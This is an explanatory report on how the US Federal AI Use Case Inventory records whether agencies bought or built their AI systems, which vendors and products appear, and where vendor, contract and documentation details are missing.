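# Commercial vendors and off-the-shelf products in the US Federal AI Use Case Inventory

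## How does the inventory record whether an AI system was bought or built?

The Federal AI Use Case Inventory is a public list of the ways US federal agencies use or plan to use artificial intelligence. Each agency compiles its own list once a year, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets the questions, merges the lists into one spreadsheet. Each row describes a use case, one specific way an agency uses AI, so the same product can appear in several rows. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, linked entries across three releases and found two Justice Department rows titled "Thomson Reuters CLEAR", one from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives and one from the US National Central Bureau.

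President Trump first required agencies to publish these inventories in December 2020, with Executive Order 13960. Congress then made the requirement law in the Advancing American AI Act, part of the 2023 defense authorization law. OMB issues new instructions for each round, based on current policy. The 2024 instructions were based on memorandum M-24-10, the Biden administration's rules for governing AI in agencies. In April 2025 OMB replaced that memorandum with M-25-21, the basis for the 2025 instructions. The statute requires the inventory, but OMB can change the questions every year and has done so in each of the last two rounds.

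### What agencies must list, and what they leave out

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to list AI uses that are in pre-deployment, in a pilot, in full operation or recently retired. This includes AI functions embedded in larger products, and it applies whether the agency or a third party developed or procured the AI. Agencies should report a use if they are unsure whether to include it.

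The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies submit nothing to the inventory. OMB also exempts AI that is part of a national security system and AI in basic or applied research, unless the research aims at an application for the agency's own use, has an approved path into operations, or already influences decisions about individuals. The inventory therefore omits vendors' work on all of these systems. A company that sells AI only to the military does not appear, and one that also sells to civilian agencies appears only for its civilian business. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) required the Defense Department to report aggregate metrics on risky uses and compliance, but not on suppliers.

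Civilian agencies can also withhold a use, or individual details about it, where disclosure would conflict with the law. The exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act count as grounds, including the one for confidential commercial information. OMB does not allow agencies to withhold information to avoid embarrassment.

### How large the inventory is

Das and colleagues counted 710 entries in the consolidated files for 2023, 2,133 for 2024 and 3,611 for 2025. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) put the 2025 increase at 105%, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* put it at nearly 70%.

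Both figures are arithmetically right, but they start from different versions of the 2024 total. On December 17, 2024, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) listed 1,757 uses from 37 agencies. Five weeks later the same page, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025), listed 2,133 uses from 41. The whole difference of 376 comes from four added agencies: the Justice Department with 240 uses, Transportation with 66, Education with 54 and the National Credit Union Administration with 16. The later total is the better baseline because the 2025 figure includes the Justice Department, which the earlier total omits.

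Even 70% probably overstates the growth in agencies' use of AI. NASA went from 18 entries to 425. Its spokeswoman, Jennifer Dooren, told FedScoop that the jump came from changes in reporting, mainly the addition of research and development uses, rather than a major change in the agency's work. Excluding NASA from both years, the total rises from 2,115 to 3,186, or about 51%.

### The purchasing questions, release by release

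In 2023 OMB published ten fields per entry, none of which concerned purchasing, so a supplier appeared only if the agency mentioned it in the title or summary. The FBI's use of Amazon Rekognition, an image-recognition service, became known this way. The entry was no longer in the Justice Department's inventory a year later, according to FedScoop's *Trump White House issues internal federal guidance on AI reporting*.

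OMB's draft instructions for the 2024 inventory would have let agencies leave out unmodified commercial off-the-shelf products (goods sold ready-made to the public) when staff used them for routine tasks such as word processing, according to FedScoop's *White House releases final guidance for 2024 AI use case inventories* (2024). The National AI Advisory Committee had urged the government to narrow its exception for common commercial products, though it accepted in *Expand the AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) that police need not disclose Microsoft Office or an iPhone used for ordinary commercial purposes. The final instructions, from August 2024, dropped the exclusion and instead told agencies to state, for every entry, whether the use relied solely on off-the-shelf or freely available products.

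The published 2024 file has a much narrower question than the one in OMB's instructions. According to Das and colleagues, it asked agencies whether the use appeared on a list of general commercial AI products and services, which had 19 tasks, such as summarizing a long report. A hospital that buys an ultrasound machine with AI inside it would answer yes to the question in OMB's instructions, because it has bought a ready-made product. It would presumably answer no to the question in the file, because reading scans is not a general office task. So a "no" in the 2024 data does not mean that the agency built the system.

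For the other 2024 question, agencies had to state whether the system was developed under contract or in-house. For contract work, they also had to give the Procurement Instrument Identifier (PIID), a number that links a purchase to public federal contract records. Clare Martorana, then the federal chief information officer, explained in *AI in Action* (Martorana, 2025) that OMB wanted to make agencies' procurement and development of AI more transparent by tying uses to specific contracts and solicitations. The wording suited commissioned software better than off-the-shelf products, because an agency that had bought a finished product had no obvious answer unless it was willing to describe the product as "developed under contract".

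For 2025, OMB added "purchased from a vendor" as an option alongside development under contract and development in-house, and replaced the contract identifier with the vendor's name. It also moved the off-the-shelf question out of the individual entries and into a separate file.

| Release | Entries | Fields | Off-the-shelf question | Bought-or-built question | Detail about the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
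| 2023 | 710 | 10 | None | None | None |
| 2024 | 2,133 | 62 | In each entry, against a list of 19 tasks | Developed under contract or in-house | Contract identifier |
| 2025 | 3,611 | 36 | In a separate list, one answer per agency for each of 20 tasks | Purchased from a vendor, or developed under contract or in-house | Vendor name |

A vendor name is easier for a casual reader to understand than a contract identifier, but it is harder to trace to a specific contract. Anyone can look up an identifier to find the supplier, the amount and the dates. A large software company may hold dozens of contracts with a single department, and nothing in the 2025 entry shows which one applies. The name is also free text, so agencies can spell it as they like. Das and colleagues did not try to compare the two fields because the fields hold different information. OMB also did not add a field for the product.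 In the main file, a product appears only where an agency puts it in the name or description of the use, or in the name of the system that received security authorization.

Agencies answered the new question more often. Among entries required to answer, the share that left the development route blank fell from about one in five in 2024 to under 3% in 2025. Clearer wording may have helped, and a change of habit at the Justice Department may have too. The department left the questions on personal information and security authorization blank in all its 2024 entries but answered both in 2025.

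### Who had to answer

In 2025 OMB required agencies to say whether a system was bought or built only for pilot and deployed uses, which limits any count of purchased systems. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent register rebuilt from OMB's file, lists 440 pilots and 1,040 deployed uses, for a total of 1,480 entries, or 41% of the inventory. Another 1,479 were in pre-deployment, which by OMB's definition includes the acquisition stage. An agency that was still buying a system could therefore list the use without naming the vendor.

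Under the more complicated 2024 rules, OMB asked the off-the-shelf question for every entry, but the contract question only for entries at certain stages of development. For uses that relied solely on a listed commercial product, agencies could skip four questions about computing resources, such as how long the team had waited for developer tools. Once those uses were in operation, agencies could also skip the question on personally identifiable information.

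The purchasing question seems to have applied to more uses than the privacy question. Das and colleagues found 548 uses for which agencies had to answer the purchasing question in both 2024 and 2025, compared with 485 for the privacy question. The two questions followed the same rule in 2025, so the difference must come from 2024.

When an agency left the commercial-product question blank, it could be impossible to tell which other questions it had to answer. The Commerce Department did not answer it in its 2024 entry for GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, so Das and colleagues could not determine whether the entry was exempt from the privacy question.

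### The commercial-products list

The separate 2025 file exists because OMB judged it impracticable for agencies to report every off-the-shelf use individually. In it, each agency states whether it uses commercial AI for each of 20 common tasks. Most are office work, such as drafting documents, transcribing meetings, sorting email and generating code. A few are less obvious, including managing security controls for information systems and unlocking phones by facial recognition.

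The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC) published the form with all its columns. Each task is listed with some commercial examples, followed by a yes or no, the name of the product, and a range for the number of licenses or users. The commission answered yes to five tasks and no to fifteen. For security controls, it named Microsoft Defender and CrowdStrike Falcon, which are also the two examples printed on the form. The examples may have influenced the answer, or the match may be a coincidence, since both products are very common.

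The new format makes the years hard to compare. The share of agencies that reported using commercial AI to summarize long reports rose from 39.0% in 2024 to 86.7% in 2025. Das and colleagues attribute such rises partly to real adoption and partly to the new format, which lets an agency answer yes once instead of entering each use.

OMB still requires a separate entry for any high-impact commercial use, even when the task is on the list. A use is high-impact when the AI's output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. This category replaced two from 2024, rights-impacting and safety-impacting. Rights-impacting uses were those whose output was a principal basis for decisions that significantly affected people's rights or their access to critical services. Safety-impacting uses were the equivalent for human safety, the environment,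 critical infrastructure and strategic assets. For example, an agency that transcribes staff meetings with a commercial tool can leave the tool on the list, but it would have to report a separate use if officials decided benefit claims mainly based on the tool's summaries.

Whether a use counts as high-impact therefore depends largely on the words "principal basis". Valerie Wirtschafter, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, called the definition "extremely narrow" in an interview with FedScoop. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, argued that it can be very hard to tell whether an output is the principal basis for a decision, and much easier to tell whether it plays any part. Most of the older designations carried over. Das and colleagues matched 272 uses that were designated rights- or safety-impacting in 2024. Agencies labeled 228 of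 them high-impact in 2025, moved 28 directly to "not high-impact", and placed the other 16 in a new category for uses presumed high-impact but found not to be.

The US International Trade Commission (USITC), a small agency, reports no AI beyond off-the-shelf products in its *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026), so the list is its entire inventory. Nine of the eleven rows name M365 Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office software, for tasks that range from sorting email to generating code, and one of the nine also names Teams. The other two rows name Meltwater for news monitoring and SAP Concur for booking travel. The commission left out nine tasks, whereas OSHRC marked unreported tasks "N".

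Every row lists the same range, 1–100 licenses or users. These figures can't be added up, because the nine Copilot rows may well describe the same few dozen people. The rows also don't show which offices use Copilot or whether the code it generates ends up in anything important. The list is still an improvement for this commission, which does not appear among the 41 agencies in the 2024 release.

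### The 2026 inventory

OMB does not appear to have published instructions for the 2026 inventory as of early December 2026. This is weak evidence that none exist, because the first version of the 2025 instructions, dated June 27, circulated inside the government without being published and became known because FedScoop obtained a copy. OMB also dropped the contract identifier in that version.

The Commerce Department has renamed its AI inventory the *Super Intelligence Use Cases Inventory* to comply with Executive Order 14434 of September 29, 2026. The department still says it must list current and planned uses and share them with the public. It is not known whether OMB will keep the vendor-name question or bring back the contract identifier.

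## Which companies and products appear, and how much of federal AI is bought?

Outside suppliers were involved in about two thirds of the AI systems that agencies were piloting or using in 2025, based on the entries where agencies answered the question. This figure is calculated from shares that Das and colleagues reported in their November 2026 study of the inventory.

The 2024 file has no ID column and agencies sometimes rename their uses, so the authors linked the releases by first pairing entries with matching identifiers or titles. They scored other possible pairs on how similar their titles, descriptions and bureaus were, and one author accepted or rejected the high-scoring pairs by hand. This produced 1,332 pairs between 2024 and 2025, and 150 uses traceable through all three releases. The authors compared answers only where the rules required one in both years, because otherwise a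 blank might just mean that the question no longer applied. The matching may have missed heavily renamed uses, so the pairs are not a random sample of the inventory.

### Bought, built or both

Das and colleagues found that all three development routes gained share between 2024 and 2025. This is possible because their totals include blank answers, which became much rarer. The last two columns of the table leave the blanks out.

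| Development route | 2024, all entries required to answer | 2025, all entries required to answer | 2024, answered only | 2025, answered only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | 31.8% | 34.1% | 40.4% | 35.0% |
| Contractor or vendor | 35.3% | 37.3% | 44.8% | 38.3% |
| Combination | 11.7% | 26.1% | 14.8% | 26.8% |
| Any outside supplier | 47.0% | 63.4% | 59.6% | 65.0% |

Excluding blank responses, the share of systems with any outside supplier rose from about 60% to 65%. The in-house and contractor-only shares both fell, and combinations of the two nearly doubled.

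The growth in combinations of contracted and in-house work probably reflects changes in labeling more than changes in how agencies made their systems. Among the 425 matched uses for which agencies answered the question in both years, the share with some in-house work rose from 60.0% to 77.4%, a net gain of about 74 systems in which the agency's own staff reportedly took part. Agencies are unlikely to have brought that much contractor work partly in-house within a year.

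OMB's rewording of the options is a more likely cause. AI Analytics' *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it* lists the 115 high-impact uses for which agencies named a vendor. Agencies labeled 75 of them "Vendor Purchased", 35 "Contracting and In House" and one "In-house Development", and gave no label for the other four. None was labeled as developed by a contractor alone. An agency that commissioned custom software may therefore have chosen "Contracting and In House" in 2025, even if its own staff wrote none of the code.

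The smaller rise in supplier involvement may not be real growth either. Of the 548 matched uses for which agencies had to answer in both years, 116 were blank in 2024 and answered in 2025. The Justice Department supplied 105 of the 110 new answers to a neighboring question about security authorization, so it probably supplied most of these as well. Justice also buys a lot of its AI, and it labeled 55 of its 57 entries in the AI Analytics register "Vendor Purchased". If the department mostly skipped the question in 2024 and answered it in 2025, that alone would raise the supplier share.

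Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports a similar level of contractor involvement from a slightly different set of entries. It counts the more than 1,600 entries from 2025 that include an answer, whether or not one was required. Contractors were involved in about 63% of these and in 72% of the deployed ones. Uses not yet deployed were split about evenly between in-house and contracted work.

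Brookings offers two explanations for the gap. Agencies may be getting better at building their own systems, which would show up first in newer projects, or they may be able to build prototypes but need vendors to put them into operation. A third possibility is that finished products need less time in development, so fewer purchased systems are at that stage at any given time.

### Does NASA distort the picture?

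A large part of NASA's surge in research entries probably falls outside the shares in the table and so did not inflate the in-house share. Agencies had to answer the bought-or-built question only for pilots and deployed uses. FedScoop reports that the overwhelming majority of NASA's uses are in pre-deployment or pilot, and NASA's *AI Inventory* describes many of its submitted activities as "in formulation or still in development".

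Even a small number of NASA pilots could change the in-house share, though. If 50 of the roughly 1,480 entries required to answer in 2025 were in-house NASA systems, removing them would bring the in-house share of all required entries back to 31.8%, the same as in 2024. It would also make the fall in the in-house share among answered entries larger. But not all of NASA's work is in-house. FedScoop describes a pilot for cataloging images in which Google is the primary partner and NASA uses Google's Gemini model for early prototypes.

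The matched uses are a better guide here, because NASA had at most 18 entries from 2024 to match, too few to explain the rise in combinations among them. NASA may affect the Brookings comparison more, because any answers it volunteered for early research would be counted among the undeployed uses.

The number of pilots and deployed uses is uncertain. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government more than doubles* (2026) gives 1,818, which is 338 more than 1,480. Exactly 338 entries are also missing from the four stages that AI Analytics lists, so the larger figure appears to be the whole inventory minus pre-deployment and retired uses, with entries of unclear stage left in. With 1,480 as the base, the shares from Das and colleagues imply that a supplier was involved in about 940 uses. That is only 26% of the full inventory, but agencies did not have to report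 supplier involvement for most of the remaining entries.

### Copilot, Claude and other general products

Microsoft is the most visible supplier. Government Executive counted 102 individual entries that use some version of Copilot. Das and colleagues found that 37 of the 45 agencies in the separate list of commercial products named Microsoft Copilot.

The 102 entries are individually reported uses of Copilot, while the 37 is a separate count of agencies that report it on the list. The US International Trade Commission reports Copilot only on the list, so it is one of the 37 agencies but has none of the 102 entries. An agency that reports Copilot separately for coding, drafting and searching could account for three entries. The number of entries therefore depends partly on where agencies chose to report the product. The Energy Department's Oak Ridge National Laboratory reported Copilot for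 Microsoft 365 and Copilot Studio individually and labeled both high-impact, which is unusual for office software.

Product names are also imprecise. "Copilot" covers several Microsoft products, including an office assistant and a tool for building chatbots. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission's *Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025) lists "Microsoft 365 apps" as the agency's product for editing images. A search for "Copilot" would miss that entry even if staff use Copilot for the task.

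Neither count is a good measure of how many people use these tools, because a chatbot deployed to 10,000 employees can take up one row in the inventory, the same as a pilot with a handful of users. In remarks reported by FedScoop, Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that more than three quarters of the large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act had deployed at least one major chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini, to at least 10,000 employees in 2025.

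Some parts of government depend much more heavily on one supplier. Brock Webb analyzed the 2024 and 2025 inventories for the principal federal statistical agencies and found that one vendor's products made up 46% of the AI they bought. AI use at these agencies grew mostly in coding tools and office copilots, and little in the systems that produce statistics. Webb attributes the concentration to the timing of approvals under FedRAMP, the program that checks the security of cloud services for federal use, rather than to a deliberate choice of vendor.

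Timing could explain a head start, since agencies can most easily adopt whichever product is approved first. It is less convincing as the whole explanation, because other agencies were using ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude by 2025, so the approval process had not shut out every competitor. Existing software licenses could produce the same pattern, because an agency that already runs its email and documents on one company's software can easily add that company's assistant. Comparing each agency's adoption dates with the approval dates would help to separate the two explanations. If the 46% fell as competitors gained approval, that would support Webb. The figure is a share of reported uses, so it doesn't measure how much of these agencies' money goes to the vendor.

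### The order to stop using Claude

Anthropic's Claude model appears 25 times in the inventory, mostly in entries from the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services, according to Government Executive. None of the 115 high-impact entries that name a vendor lists Anthropic as the supplier.

Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its tools for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The defense secretary then labeled the company a supply chain risk (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026, *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*). The Trump administration also ordered federal agencies to end their contracts with Anthropic and stop using its software, Government Executive reported. As of December 2026, it is unclear whether the order still applies or how far agencies have complied. The 25 entries don't show this, because agencies prepared them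 for the 2025 reporting round.

An order like this is also hard to check against the inventory, because agencies can get a model through another company. Brookings, citing the Wall Street Journal, notes that the Defense Department used Claude through its contract with Palantir, a data-analysis company. A civilian agency with a similar arrangement could enter "Palantir" in the vendor field and would not have to mention Claude anywhere.

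### The suppliers of high-impact systems

The companies are quite different in the high-impact entries, where specialized suppliers outnumber chatbot makers. The counts below come from the vendor names that AI Analytics copied from OMB's file.

| Company | Entries | What agencies use its products for |
|---|---|---|
| NEC | 9 | Facial recognition at borders and airports, and in investigations |
| Axon | 5 | Storing, transcribing and redacting police video, and sharing camera feeds |
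| SAS | 4 | Classifying federal prisoners and their arrest records, and decisions about their treatment and medical placement |
| Palantir | 3 | Data analysis for law enforcement, and health records at the State Department |
| Thomson Reuters | 3 | License-plate searches and legal research |
| IBM | 3 | Checking company registrations and matching records in immigration verification, and finding disability claims that are likely to succeed |
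| Clearview AI | 1 | Facial recognition at the US Marshals Service, using photos gathered from the web |

These counts depend on how agencies filled in the vendor field. One Justice Department entry lists Motorola as the vendor of a system called "Thomson Reuters Vigilant Vehicle Manager", and another lists Westlaw, a Thomson Reuters service. Including both would raise the Thomson Reuters count from three entries to five.

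Named vendors can also differ widely in how much of a system they supplied. For one border system, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) lists NEC as supplying the "algorithm only". SAS may have built the four prison tools listed under its name, or the Bureau of Prisons may have written them with SAS's statistical software. The bureau marked all four as purchased, which suggests that SAS built them but does not prove it.

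General-purpose models also appear here. The Social Security Administration names Microsoft and OpenAI as vendors for a deployed tool that helps with vocational assessments in disability cases. It labeled the tool a combination of contracted and in-house work, which is consistent with an agency application that runs on a commercial model. The IBM disability model in the table picks out claims where approval is "highly likely" and the medical evidence is easy to get, so staff can decide them quickly.

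The list leans heavily toward law enforcement, with Justice and Homeland Security accounting for 91 of the 115 entries. The Department of Veterans Affairs has 215 of the government's 445 high-impact uses but none of the entries with a vendor name, so readers can identify its suppliers only where a title or description mentions a product. One is GE, whose Logiq E10 ultrasound machine has an entry marked as purchased, though not as high-impact. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) cites the department's use of another supplier's product, an Edwards Lifesciences monitoring platform that runs software to predict low blood pressure. A ranking based on the vendor field alone would leave out much of the government's medical AI.

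### When the named company is not the contractor

Mobile Fortify is a facial recognition app used by officers at two Homeland Security agencies, CBP and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Each agency has its own entry for the app, and both name NEC. CBP marks the app as purchased from a vendor. ICE marks it as a combination and explains in the vendor field that it gets NEC's technology through CBP and "does not contract directly with NEC", as AI Analytics shows. Counting vendor names would give NEC two customers, and without ICE's explanation readers could not tell that only CBP reports buying from the company.

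According to their titles, six entries from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), part of the Justice Department, cover products that ATF gets access to through outside police forces. It uses Palantir through a state law enforcement system, and ShotSpotter, which detects gunshots, through state or local systems. The other four come through partners in the High Intensity Drug Trafficking Areas program, which brings federal, state and local police together: Axon's Fusus for camera feeds, Cell Hawk for phone records, and license-plate readers from Flock Safety and Leonardo.

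ATF labeled all six "Vendor Purchased". The state or local agency may well have signed the contract, in which case a search of federal contract records would not find it. The label still shows that ATF did not build the tool.

Some entries may not involve a sale. The National Institutes of Health marked its use of Pangolin as purchased from a vendor, although *From the firm- to the application-level* describes Pangolin as a widely used public tool. The Bureau of Prisons did the same for a heart-disease risk calculator that the American College of Cardiology offers free online. One Homeland Security entry names the State Department as its vendor. The 65% is therefore better read as the share of systems that came at least partly from outside the agency than as the share the agency paid a company for.

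### What contract spending adds

The inventory has no field for cost, so spending figures have to come from contract records. Denford and colleagues found 1,743 new federal contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description and effective dates between September 2023 and March 2026. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion under these contracts, which could eventually be worth up to $91.8 billion.

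The Defense Department accounts for 98.9% of that potential value but submits nothing to the inventory, so by this measure the inventory omits nearly all of the value. All other agencies together account for about $1.1 billion. Large, established vendors hold most of the contract value, but 87% of the firms have only one or two contracts.

Growth is harder to judge because the two batches cover different lengths of time. The previous batch covered about 20 months and $675 million in commitments, while the latest covers about 30 months. Commitments rose roughly elevenfold in total but about sevenfold per month.

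Contract data also miss much of what the inventory includes. An agency that adds Copilot to its Microsoft licenses, or buys an ultrasound machine with built-in AI, may sign a contract that doesn't mention AI. Conversely, a purchase of computing capacity could be a large AI contract without being a use case. Agencies buy models and the infrastructure to run them as well as finished systems, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. The two records can differ widely. NASA, for example, has 425 inventory entries but only 71 contracts in the spending data, with a potential value of $45 million.

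Spending totals vary widely with the method. *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025), from the market-research service GovWin IQ, puts AI contract commitments at $5.6 billion over three fiscal years, with growth of just 6%. Denford and colleagues found $675 million over 20 months within that period. At GovWin's average rate, those 20 months would come to about $3.1 billion, more than four times as much.

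## How well does the inventory document purchased systems?

For most AI systems that agencies are piloting or using, the 2025 inventory shows whether the agency bought or built them. It is much harder to learn who sold a system, which contract paid for it, or how the vendor trained and tested it.

### Missing vendor names

Agencies filled in the vendor field for 115 of their 445 high-impact uses (26%), according to the list that AI Analytics copied from OMB's file. The table combines that list with agency totals from AI Analytics' register of the whole inventory.

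| Agency | High-impact uses | Vendor field filled in | Placeholder instead of a name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 215 | 0 | 0 |
| Justice | 114 | 57 | 5 |
| Homeland Security | 55 | 34 | 4 |
| Energy | 29 | 9 | 2 |
| All others | 32 | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 445 | 115 | 11 |

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) accounts for nearly two thirds of the blanks. The other agencies together filled in the field exactly half the time.

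VA apparently recorded how it got most of its systems but not which companies supplied them. On OMB's 2025 form, a single question covers whether the agency bought the system and, "if applicable", the vendor's name. In figures from Das and colleagues, the bought-or-built part was blank for only seven of the 548 matched uses that required an answer in both years, a group that included many VA systems.

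Some of the blanks are legitimate, because an agency that built a system itself has no vendor to name and OMB did not require an answer for systems still in development. Deployed systems are therefore a fairer test. Percentages in the Das study imply that agencies had 227 deployed high-impact uses, and AI Analytics counts 99 with something in the vendor field, or 44%.

Brookings found a 72% contractor share among all deployed uses. If that share also holds for the 227 high-impact ones, about 163 had an outside supplier, and agencies left at least 64 of those suppliers unnamed. The true number would be smaller if VA builds more of its own systems than other agencies do.

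### Concealed vendor names

Eleven of the 115 filled-in fields contain no name. ICE wrote "Law Enforcement Sensitive" for four facial recognition uses. The FBI wrote "AI Service Provider" for three license-plate readers and a translation and image-analysis tool, and the US Marshals Service wrote "Vendor proprietary" for an investigative tool. Idaho National Laboratory entered "Not available" twice. Another six list only a government office, open-source development or, in one case, the programming language Python. Readers can therefore identify an outside supplier from this field for 98 high-impact uses, or 22% of all high-impact uses.

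Some of this may be lawful, because the Freedom of Information Act's exemptions also protect certain law enforcement techniques. OMB tells agencies to publish everything except the protected details, and ICE appears to have done that.

But other offices named their suppliers for very similar tools. ATF, which is in the same department as the FBI, named Flock Safety, Leonardo and Motorola for license-plate readers. The Marshals Service named Clearview AI for facial recognition, and ICE itself named Motorola for license-plate reading.

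Naming the supplier behind a national security investigation might help a suspect more than naming the supplier at an airport gate. Withholding a name as "vendor proprietary" is harder to defend, because federal contract records normally make suppliers' names public. AI Analytics counts 24 entries that agencies marked as withheld, mostly citing legal limits or the risk of disclosure. None came from Justice or Homeland Security, whose placeholders give no further explanation.

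The field can be useful when agencies fill it in. Reporters had revealed that ICE officers were using the Mobile Fortify app before the public knew whose facial recognition it ran on. The 2025 inventory identified the vendor as NEC, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*.

### Tracing a system to its contract

Since OMB dropped the contract identifier, some 2025 entries are especially hard to trace to a purchase. CBP names five contractors for its translation app, including Deloitte, but does not explain what each one did. The Justice Department has a single department-wide entry for digital forensics, whose vendor field begins "These tools include, for example" and lists three products.

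How much the public lost depends on how many agencies gave usable identifiers in 2024, and no count appears to have been published. Well under half of the entries required to answer probably gave a usable identifier, because only 47% of them reported any outside supplier and OMB asked for an identifier only where an agency had developed the system under contract. For example, *Leveraging AI for Metadata Tagging for Enterprise Data Catalog of CDC* gives "N/A" as the identifier for a dataset-tagging tool built in-house at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

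The Justice Department probably supplied few identifiers that year, because it seems to have left the purchasing question mostly blank. So for many police tools, the public may have gained a company name in 2025 without losing an identifier.

A vendor name also covers cases that an identifier can't, such as products that ATF accesses through state and local police. This is a good reason to ask for the name in addition to any identifier that exists.

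Readers can sometimes get around the problem by finding the same system in the 2024 file and using its identifier from that file. This works only for systems that appear in both years, and Das and colleagues could match just 1,332 of the 3,611 entries from 2025. The 2025 file itself has 704 entries without an ID, so future readers will have the same trouble. Brookings recommends that OMB publish a consistent ID for every use.

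### Documentation, training data and code

OMB also removed three questions from the 2024 form that would have been useful for judging purchases:

- Had the agency made information about the system's performance and intended use available for internal review?
- Did documentation of the training and evaluation data show that the data suited the purpose?
- Did the agency have access to the code?

On the question about performance and intended use, Das and colleagues found that agencies reported complete documentation for only 17.2% of the 2024 entries, limited documentation for 31.9%, and no documentation for 16.3%. The remaining 35% or so had none of these answers. Among the entries that had one, agencies reported complete documentation for about one in four.

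These figures combine purchased and in-house systems, so they can't show whether purchased systems are worse documented. No published analysis appears to separate the two. Either group could plausibly be better documented. A vendor may refuse to share details of its training data. On the other hand, a company that sells medical devices has to document them for regulators, while an in-house team with a small pilot may write very little down. Anyone with the 2024 file could compare the two groups, because each row covers both a system's source and its documentation. The Justice Department's blank answers would be a problem for that comparison.

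The loss of the code question matters more for purchased systems because an agency that can't see a product's code depends on the vendor to find and explain many of its faults. OMB still asks whether a project includes custom-developed code and requests a link if the code is open source. For an ordinary proprietary product, an agency would probably answer "no" and leave the link blank, whether or not the vendor had let it inspect the code.

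One 2025 change should have improved the record on purchased systems. In 2024 OMB asked agencies to describe only the training and evaluation data they owned, so an agency that bought a finished model might have had nothing to report. In 2025 it asked about any data used for training or evaluation, including the vendor's.

Of the 548 matched uses, 140 gained a description of their data and 46 lost one. Justice accounts for 105 of the gains and VA for 34 of the losses. But Das and colleagues found that the new answers offered little detail, so the public has learned little about vendors' data from the broader question so far.

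Agencies left fewer required answers blank on the shorter 2025 form, which gives OMB a reasonable argument for shortening it. The argument is weaker for the code question, which was multiple choice and would have taken most agencies very little time to answer.

### Common commercial tools

The separate list of commercial products does not record what data employees enter or who checks the output. As a result, the public knows least about how agencies use some of their most widespread AI tools.

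OMB justifies the list by how common AI is becoming in commercial software, and that argument is hard to dispute for routine office work. More than 50,000 people at VA use commercial AI products such as Copilot Chat, Grammarly and GitHub Copilot, according to *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare* (Oliverio, 2026). A separate row for each purpose would make the entries that readers most need harder to find.

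Agencies must report high-impact uses separately, but this rule helps only if the agency recognizes the use as high-impact, and VA didn't do so for its chat tools. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined Microsoft's Copilot Chat and VA GPT, which VA made itself. Staff could use both with patient information. The inspectors found 135 prompts in an internal library where staff shared them, and 79 were clinical. The most common clinical tasks were drafting notes and summarizing patients' care.

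VA did not identify either tool as needing the minimum risk practices. Its leaders compared the tools to search engines and emphasized that individual users were responsible for them. Yet VA had classified Ambient AI Scribe, which also drafts clinical notes, as high-impact, so it required testing before deployment and human oversight. If a clinician's review makes a Copilot note low-risk, it would seem to do the same for a note from the scribe.

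VA also had no way to measure how widely staff used the chat tools for clinical work, and it did not label AI-generated notes, so it would have struggled to report this use accurately even if it had tried. In response to the review, VA agreed with a recommendation to evaluate the chat tools as high-impact.

A tool's capabilities can also change while its product name on the list stays the same. Neither chat tool could search the web at the time of the inspection, but VA later reported that Copilot Chat could, and the entry on the list would be the same before and after. Readers who compared VA's approach with Oak Ridge National Laboratory's high-impact label for Copilot would conclude that the product needed more scrutiny at the laboratory than in VA's hospitals.

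OMB could ask for one entry per product at each agency, with a few questions about data and oversight. That would avoid thousands of rows, but a single entry for Copilot might not distinguish clinical uses from ordinary office work.

### How a new risk category removed a question about Accurint

LexisNexis Accurint is a commercial service for searching records about people. The Justice Department described its outputs in identical words in 2024 and 2025, but changed the use's classification from "rights-impacting" to "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact". In 2024 the department had to state whether it had completed an impact assessment, but it left the answer blank. In 2025 the question no longer applied, so the missing answer no longer showed up as a gap. The public therefore never learned whether anyone had assessed Accurint's effects.

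The new category may be correct. OMB's test depends on how an agency uses a product, and an investigator who looks up an old address in Accurint presumably doesn't base a major decision on the result alone. However, Justice had to justify the category, and it used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries in that category. Justice wrote that the output is not a principal basis for a significant decision, but the sentence doesn't include how staff use Accurint or what they check before acting on a result.

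By contrast, the Justice Department's pardon office lists a similar product, a LexisNexis people search, as high-impact. A background search may have more influence on a pardon than on an investigation, but readers can't tell from the department's standard sentence whether anyone considered the difference.

VA's ultrasound machines raise the same problem. In 2024, VA classified two entries for the Vivid product line as both rights-impacting and safety-impacting. In 2025, it reported the same output for both but classified only one as high-impact, and it explained neither decision. Agencies do not have to give a reason when they move a use directly to "not high-impact", and they gave none for 18 of the 28 matched uses they moved this way.

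### What outside reviewers found

In December 2023, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published a review of large civilian agencies' inventories and told 15 of the agencies to add required information and bring their data into line with the guidance. Das and colleagues note that GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 inventories. OMB had not yet asked about purchasing, so the finding is limited evidence about vendor names in particular, but it suggests that agencies' answers needed more checking than they were getting.

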